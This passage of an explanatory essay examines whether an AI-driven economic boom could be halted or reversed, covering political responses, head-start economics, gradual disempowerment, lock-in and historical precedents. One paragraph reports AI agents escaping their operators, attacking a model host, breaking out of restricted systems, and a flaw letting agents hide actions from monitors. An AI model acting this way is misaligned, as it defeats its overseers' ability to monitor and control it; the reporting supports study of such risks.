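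The US government has so far refused to provide it. Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). His administration persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments cover safety practices and do not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

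A later government could decide differently. In a September poll, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

Amodei describes a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. Nobody tried such a pause in 2026, so there is no evidence from that year that it would fail. There is also no evidence from that year that anyone could halt a spreading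 network of robot factories, which would probably be harder than halting training at a few companies.

### The cost of going back

Halting further automation would leave the existing machines at work. To undo the automation already in place, people would have to take back the jobs those machines do, and this would get more expensive in two ways.

One obstacle to reversing automation is the output that would be lost, which depends on how much the economy has grown. If output has doubled three times since automation began, returning to the old methods would cut it by about seven-eighths. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point in three years. By then, pensions, hospitals and the army might all rely on the extra output.

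The other obstacle is lost ability, which depends more on how much time has passed. Workers retire without training successors, colleges close their courses, and professional bodies stop setting standards for work that nobody does. Firms also replace buildings and vehicles designed for people. If new factories have no canteens and new lorries have no cabs, former workers can't simply return to their jobs.

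A slow transition can be just as hard to undo as a fast one. Three years after a fast transition, most former electricians would still know their trade, but giving up the extra output would be painful. Forty years after a slow one, hardly anyone would remember how to do the work.

High costs also do not make reversal impossible. A society could give people back some kinds of work, such as teaching or judging court cases, and leave the rest to machines. It could also pay people to keep up important skills, as armies do with reservists. If later generations refused to go back because they were better off, that would be a choice, and they could reverse it as long as they kept enough skills and control.

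AI systems that escaped their operators would be harder to deal with, because they could stay even if no one wanted them to. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

OpenAI later told agents to try to break out of its restricted research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, although OpenAI found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Escape is therefore already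 a practical problem, but surviving for years would be much harder, since large models need a lot of computing power and people could still switch off the data centres where they found them.

### What a head start is worth

Fast growth also makes it more important who starts first. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate and one starts earlier, its advantage is:

leader's output / follower's output = 2^(head start / doubling time)

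If one of two otherwise identical economies starts growing two years before the other, its output will be 6% larger when both grow by 3% a year, and four times as large when both double every year. That ratio stays the same as long as both grow at the same rate. For example, if the leader has 4 units of output and the follower has 1, ten years of annual doubling bring them to 4,096 and 1,024, so the leader's output is still four times as large.

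The lead changes if one side saves a larger share of its output. In the earlier example of machines that can each build one more a year, saving half of output gave continuous growth of 45% a year, and saving a fifth gave 15%. At those rates, the ratio of the first economy's output to the second's grows 20-fold in ten years. Saving more can help the follower as easily as the leader. A country that started with a quarter of the leader's output but saved half of it would catch up in less than five years if the leader saved only a fifth.

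Leads also widen when growth is hyperbolic, because the larger economy grows faster. The next table compares the earlier example, an economy whose first doubling takes 20 years, with a leader that follows the same equation but starts twice as large.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 19 | 40 | 1.9 | 21 |

The lead widens mostly just before year 20, when the formula gives the leader infinite output, so the largest leads it predicts are the least reliable.

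Even without hyperbolic growth, one country could come to produce most of the world's output if its rivals were slow to respond. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output starts to double its output every year, as some engineering estimates suggest an automated economy could, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. Its share would rise to 39% after one year and 56% after two, passing half after about 20 months. If its output doubled every three years instead, it would pass half after about five and a half years.

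Its final share depends on when the others begin to double every year as well:

| Delay before the rest of the world starts doubling | Leader's share from then on |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 56% |
| 3 years | 71% |
| 5 years | 90% |

### Could one country outgrow the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson expects growth to become faster than exponential after AGI, which would let the largest economy pull away until it produced over 99% of world output. It could then dominate other countries without attacking them. He also considers four objections.

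**Trade.** Countries that trade freely grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States has about 25% of world output, and a bloc of everyone else would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks an AI lead could give the United States that much, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but an economy that grew eightfold relative to all the others would go from 25% to 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

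**Self-sufficiency.** No country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss to gain dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, without any fall in output.

**Copying.** Davidson finds most convincing the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did. They can take robots and chips apart, and train their own AI on answers from the leader's systems. Competing American companies would also want to sell AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI system might show German workers how to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have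 to forbid many profitable sales.

If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later follow that precedent and leave the remaining 25 behind. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join the first split. A shared ideology might hold the 51 together, though, and a single country would have a government to stop it from splitting.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The most likely version is a group of American allies that extends today's limits on chip exports to hold back authoritarian countries. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that secrets would leak far less once AI systems did all the sensitive research,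 because no human spy could join them. That might protect designs inside a laboratory, but it wouldn't stop customers from taking exported robots apart to copy them.

Davidson leaves out military action, which is a large omission. In the example above, the rest of the world's share would fall from 75% to 10% in five years. Countries with nuclear weapons would have the motive and the time to threaten the leader during that period.

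An economic lead would also tend to disappear eventually, because the leader would reach the limits of technology and resources and the others would catch up. On Earth this might not take long, since energy use that doubled every 1.2 years would outgrow all the solar power available on land within about ten years.

Davidson argues that the leading country could use its temporary advantage to claim resources in space, including almost all of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If countries divided up the solar system in proportion to their output, a country with 90% of output at the time would keep 90% of the resources, even after everyone had the same technology. This would make its lead permanent if the other countries respected its claim or could not challenge it.

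He also thinks it plausible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If the company acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before rivals matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns.

### When states no longer need their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even without a foreign rival, a country could lose the power to redirect events. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Workers can strike, officials can refuse orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

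AI could remove this source of influence one reasonable decision at a time. Firms would replace workers to cut costs, and governments would replace officials to provide faster service. Tax revenue would then come mostly from the owners of machines. American workers now receive about 53% of output. If their share fell to 5%, even taxing all their pay would raise only 5% of output, so the government would have far more reason to please the owners of machines than the workers. Those owners could spend their wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder to pass laws that restored people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen without a coup and without any AI system that plots against people.

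Speed would make it harder to respond. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes 13% larger in the four years between US presidential elections, while one that doubles every year becomes 16 times as large. Voters in the faster economy would be judging policies made for a very different one.

People can, however, keep political power without working. Retired people do, and governments court their votes. Norway stayed a democracy after it became rich from oil, which needs few workers. But retired people live among workers who can still strike, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. These examples suggest that citizens would be in a stronger position if they secured a share in the ownership of machines, and laws to protect it, while governments still needed their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore more convincing as a warning about what happens if nobody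 acts than as a forecast that action would fail.

### Lock-in

Past regimes eventually changed because their rulers died, their heirs disagreed, their officials became disloyal or their enemies defeated them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. An institution could last for millions of years or more if it did the following:

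1. It records its goals in detail, for example by storing AI systems that understand them and can answer questions about new cases.
2. It keeps many exact copies and repairs any that change.
3. It gives the work of government, policing and defence to AI systems that pursue those goals, and checks them against the stored originals.
4. It becomes powerful enough that no outsider can overthrow it.

Digital copying makes the second step easy. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution repairs the copies annually to match the majority version. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years on average. With 11 copies, this would happen about once in two billion years. These figures assume that copies fail independently. A flaw that they all share, or a deliberate attack on all of them, could defeat the system much sooner.

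The other steps are harder. The third requires AI systems that reliably do what their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Rulers who tried to make their power permanent might lose it to their own AI systems, and that outcome might be just as permanent for everyone else. The fourth requires an end to serious competition, through conquest, a world government or an agreement that all the major powers enforce. Copying by rivals and alliances among weaker countries both make this harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that such stability would be technically possible, not that it is likely.

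In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that lock-in soon after the arrival of AGI could preserve whatever values and beliefs the winners held at the time, including serious moral mistakes that later generations would otherwise have corrected. He recommends maintaining many different societies and keeping options open for as long as possible.

Lock-in can happen without fast growth. One of MacAskill's examples is Confucianism, which Chinese emperors made their official ideology in the second century BC. It kept that position, with interruptions, for about two thousand years, during which the economy grew very slowly. AI systems could enforce an ideology just as well in an economy that grew by 2% a year. Faster growth adds to the danger mainly by giving one group a large lead before others can respond.

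Lock-in also conflicts with the argument that nobody can stop. That argument relies on rivals who keep each other racing, while lock-in requires one group to have beaten its rivals or made a lasting agreement with them. That group could slow the machines down if it wanted to. Both arguments could still be right at different times, if the rivals were unable to stop racing until one of them won and became impossible to remove.

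OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points out that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power but also makes it expensive for any one company to pause. A world authority strong enough to halt automation everywhere might also be strong enough to entrench itself. An agreement that several governments verify and enforce on each other would carry less of that risk, but it would be easier to break.

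## Whether past economic transformations were reversed

Earlier transformations partially test these claims. Several societies lost most of what they had gained in a boom, some governments held back a technology for decades, and industrial countries later changed who benefited from their factories. These economies all grew far more slowly than the AI forecasts assume.

### Booms that faded or collapsed

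The western Roman Empire is the clearest case of collapse. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people in the second century and well under 100,000 by the late sixth. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how mass-produced pottery and tiled roofs disappeared from Britain in the fifth century, and how potters there stopped using the wheel for almost 300 years.

Nobody has reliable figures for Roman output, but lead from ancient silver smelting, preserved in Greenland's ice, gives indirect evidence. The lead is a better guide to mining than to total output. Lead pollution plunged in the second century, around the time of a great plague, and stayed low for more than 500 years. The last western emperor lost his throne three centuries after that plunge, so part of the economy may have been shrinking long before the state fell.

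Records are better for China under the Song dynasty. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021) estimates Chinese output from data on farmland, harvests, salt, metals and other items. The table rescales these estimates so that the year 980 equals 100.

| Year | Output | Population | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1020 | 163 | 133 | 123 |
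| 1120 | 296 | 337 | 88 |
| 1400 | 178 | 193 | 92 |
| 1500 | 299 | 316 | 95 |
| 1700 | 461 | 372 | 124 |
| 1840 | 800 | 1,111 | 72 |

China's output tripled in 140 years, but output per head peaked early and was falling long before invaders took northern China in 1127. The Mongols conquered the rest in the following century. Output in 1400 was 40% lower than in 1120 and took about another century to recover.

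The series has no estimates between 1120 and 1400. Van Zanden and Bolt point out in *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* that grain determined about three-quarters of an earlier version of the series. Growing trades such as silk, tea and printing hardly affect it. This casts more doubt on the figures for output per head than on the fall in total output, which closely follows the fall in population.

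Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, uses "efflorescence" for a spurt in which population and living standards rise together but growth does not become self-sustaining. A cluster of new methods in farming, transport or manufacturing raises output, and trade expands. After a few decades the methods have spread as far as they usefully can, no comparable cluster of inventions follows, and population growth absorbs any further gains. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, adds that a society usually keeps its new methods and higher income for generations, unless war, plague or the loss of markets destroys them.

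His main example is Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic. Better ships, drained land, and peat and wind power helped its output roughly quadruple between the early sixteenth century and the 1640s. Output per head rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, but two centuries later it was only 4.4% above its 1590s level. Population fell from 876,000 in the 1670s to about 749,000 in the first years of the nineteenth century.

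Van Zanden, who helped build the Dutch series, rejects Goldstone's reading of it. In *Persistent but not consistent*, van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2012) found that output per head grew by an average of 0.19% a year between 1347 and 1807, though growth was highly unstable. Van Zanden and Bolt fit a trend to all the annual figures and find no clear break. They argue that Goldstone compares peaks with troughs in data too noisy for such comparisons. For example, the series shows an implausible 24% growth in 1547.

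The disagreement matters less for the question of reversal than it seems, because on both readings Holland kept most of its gains but did not take off. Growth of 0.19% a year takes about 365 years to double output per head. Holland's productivity did fall for a time, however. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, report that total factor productivity grew by 0.64% a year from 1540 to 1620, then fell sharply until 1665, with no lasting rise over 1540–1800 as a whole.

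### Fewer and milder contractions

In his reply to Goldstone, Broadberry argues that booms in Italy and Spain before the nineteenth century were followed by equally large declines. In Britain and Holland, from the mid-fourteenth century, booms were followed by plateaus instead, so each boom started from a higher level than the last.

Broadberry and Wallis generalise this by splitting long-run growth into two parts:

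long-run growth = (share of good years × average growth in them) − (share of bad years × average fall in them)

The next table applies this to output per head in 18 European and New World countries that are now rich. Most of its figures appear in an earlier version, *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (Broadberry and Wallis, 2017).

| | 1820–70 | 1950–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Years with growth | 66% | 88% |
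| Average growth in those years | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Years with a fall | 34% | 12% |
| Average fall in those years | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Long-run growth per year | 1.4% | 2.6% |

Long-run growth nearly doubled in the later period, even though growth in good years was slower. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79% of the improvement to fewer and milder contractions. They also find that fast growth in good years has usually come with steep falls in bad ones, so fast growth alone is a poor reason to expect an AI boom to last.

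They consider whether the shift away from farming, better technology, population change or government stabilisation policy made contractions rarer, and conclude that none of these explains much. They favour political institutions as the explanation. When contracts depend on who is in power, a change of rulers breaks up business relationships and output falls, but trade can survive the change if courts apply the same rules to everybody. If that is right, an AI transition that overturned a country's politics could also make its growth less secure.

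Part of the finding may come from poor data. Suppose an economy grows by a steady 1% a year, but historians' estimates are alternately 3% too high and 3% too low. The economy will seem to grow by about 7% one year and shrink by about 5% the next. As records improve, these false contractions disappear. Revisions to the estimates for Britain in 1700–50 had a similar effect. In the 2017 version, output per head fell by an average of 4.3% in bad years and rose by 4.8% in good ones, while the revised figures are 2.8% and 2.9%. The decline in contractions since 1950 is much too large for such errors alone to explain, but the medieval comparisons are less secure.

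### Why the world kept farming and industry

Some societies have given up farming. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands descended from Polynesian farmers but lived by fishing and hunting, because their crops would not grow there. Many people in Neolithic Britain grew less grain after about 3300 BC and went back to herding and gathering wild food. Some countries have also lost much of their industry. In Georgia, output fell by about 70% between 1990 and 1994 as the Soviet Union and its trade links broke up. But the world as a whole has never abandoned farming or industry, for two main reasons.

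Population growth is one reason a transformation can be hard to reverse. Once population has grown to the limit that a new technology allows, as in Kremer's model, giving up the technology would cause famine. The world had perhaps 4 million people before farming and now has more than 8 billion, about half of whom depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser. A small group with empty land or a coast rich in food can stop farming, but there is far too little wild food for everyone to do so.

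This ratchet would work differently with AI because the fast-growing population would be machines. Their owners could scrap them without starving anyone, at least until people came to rely on what the machines produced. That dependence could develop within years, whereas the farming ratchet took many generations.

The other reason is that knowledge survives in several places at once. Greeks lost the ability to write after their palaces fell around 1200 BC, and about four centuries later they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. The potter's wheel likewise survived in continental Europe while Britain did without it. Tasmanians were isolated and had no neighbours from whom to relearn lost skills. A technique can also die out without spreading. Broadberry and Wallis note that ironmakers in northern Song China widely used coke seven centuries before Abraham Darby rediscovered the method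 in England.

AI models would be unusually hard to lose because anyone with enough storage can copy them, but the hardware they run on would be unusually easy to lose. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns. A war that destroyed those firms could interrupt chip production for years, even if every textbook survived.

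### Technologies that people held back

The best-known story of a country giving up a technology is about guns in Japan. Japanese armies used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth-century civil wars. The Tokugawa shoguns, who won those wars, then licensed gunmaking and ordered fewer guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presents this as a return to the sword.

The story that Japan gave up guns is oversimplified. Japan gave up large-scale warfare and stopped improving its guns, but lords kept their arsenals, and the historian David Howell has shown that farmers owned large numbers of guns, mainly to protect crops from animals. The limits on guns lasted about 250 years because the shoguns had beaten their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers quickly began to buy and copy western weapons.

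Some countries have rejected or given up nuclear power. Austria built a reactor and voted in 1978 not to switch it on, Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last three in 2023. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. New reactors had also become expensive in many places, and countries could burn coal and gas or import electricity instead. China built dozens of reactors over the same period, so these countries' decisions did not stop the use of nuclear power elsewhere.

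Supersonic airliners had weaker support. The US Congress stopped funding one in 1971, and the government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and airlines operated only 14. The ban was easy to enforce because everyone under the flight path would hear the sonic boom. It had lasted half a century when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025.

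Human cloning would be easier to hide, yet no one has produced a confirmed case. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, but they also give up little by doing so, because attempts usually fail and infertile couples have other treatments. Scientists have been less restrained with gene editing. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court sent him to prison.

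English textile workers tried to stop mechanisation by breaking machines, most famously in the Luddite attacks of 1811–16. They failed because employers who kept their machines could undersell those who gave them up, and because the government sent thousands of troops and, in 1812, made destroying knitting frames punishable by death. Farm labourers had more success in 1830, when they destroyed hundreds of threshing machines. Many farmers were slow to replace the machines, since labour was cheap and threshing by machine saved little money.

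| Technology | Cost of going without | Breaches easy to see | Pressure from rivals | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Low in peacetime | Partly | Very weak until 1853 | Swords and bows |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Yes | Weak | Other power stations |
| Supersonic airliners | Low | Yes | Weak | Ordinary jets |
| Human cloning | Very low | No | Weak | Other fertility treatments |
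| Textile machines | High | Yes | Strong | Hand work, at a higher cost |

Restraint held where people lost little by it and no rival could exploit it. It didn't depend on easy verification, as cloning shows, and easy verification wasn't enough to save the hand workers. Banning AI that could do most human work would resemble banning the textile machines, because people would give up a lot and rivals could benefit, so a long unilateral ban is unlikely to last. But the Luddites were fighting their own government. A group of governments that wanted to restrain AI would have the law, the police and the supply of chips on its side, and none of these five cases tested anything similar.

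### Changing who gained from industry

British cotton mills employed young children for 12 hours a day or more. Parliament passed laws against the worst abuses in 1802 and 1819, but they had little effect without professional inspectors. In 1833 Parliament banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under 13 to nine hours a day and appointed four inspectors. Later laws shortened the working day for women and teenagers, and voting rights gradually spread. Industrial countries used steamships and modern guns to conquer much of Africa and Asia, but most of those colonies became independent between 1945 and 1975.

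The table dates these corrections from the opening of Richard Arkwright's water-powered cotton mill in 1771. The doublings are rough estimates.

| Correction | Years after 1771 | Doublings of British output by then |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits on child labour, 1833 | 62 | 1.5 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills, 1847 | 76 | 2 |
| Votes for all men, 1918 | 147 | 4 |
| Indian independence, 1947 | 176 | 4.5 |

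An economy that doubled every year would go through all these doublings in under five years. That would be long enough if reform depended mainly on wealth, for instance because richer parents no longer needed their children's wages. But reformers also needed time to gather evidence, organise, lose votes and try again. The first factory law with inspectors came 31 years after the first factory law. An economy that doubled every year for that long would become two billion times as large, far beyond what the Earth could support. People would have to make such corrections much faster than they did before, or make them in advance.

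The need for workers mattered most in struggles over political power. A general strike in 1893 helped Belgian men win the vote, although richer and better-educated men got extra votes. Britain gave all men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. In India, about a thousand senior British officials depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and railway workers. A mutiny by Indian sailors in 1946 showed how fragile that arrangement had become.

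Britain restricted child labour even though mill children could not vote, employers could easily replace them, and most of their parents could not vote either. Religious campaigners, landowners who disliked the mill owners, and some mill owners pushed for the reforms and won them. Moral pressure and quarrels among the powerful could therefore still produce reforms in an automated economy, but strikes could not. Britain's record suggests that people without economic leverage may win protection much sooner than they win power. Some of the initial outcomes were never reversed, including many colonial borders and much of the income gap between the countries that industrialised early and the rest.

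### How much a few cases can prove

Farming and industry are the only two transformations comparable to the one AI might bring, and neither was reversed. Two cases are too few to show that reversal is unlikely in general. Even if each had an independent 50% chance of being reversed, there would be a one-in-four chance that both lasted. The reasons they lasted, population and knowledge being spread across many places, are better evidence, but only where they also apply to AI.

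The way historians choose cases makes lasting transformations look more common than they were, because people call a change a revolution after it has lasted. If Song China had kept growing, historians might now date the Industrial Revolution to the eleventh century. Counting every earlier boom as the possible start of an industrial revolution would make failure the usual result, although none of those booms had machines that could do the work of people.

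The five examples of restraint are also too few to separate the effects of cost, verification, rivals and substitutes, especially since low cost and weak rivals nearly always occurred together. They disprove the claim that people never hold back a technology once it exists, but we can't use them to estimate the odds of holding back one that every major power wants.
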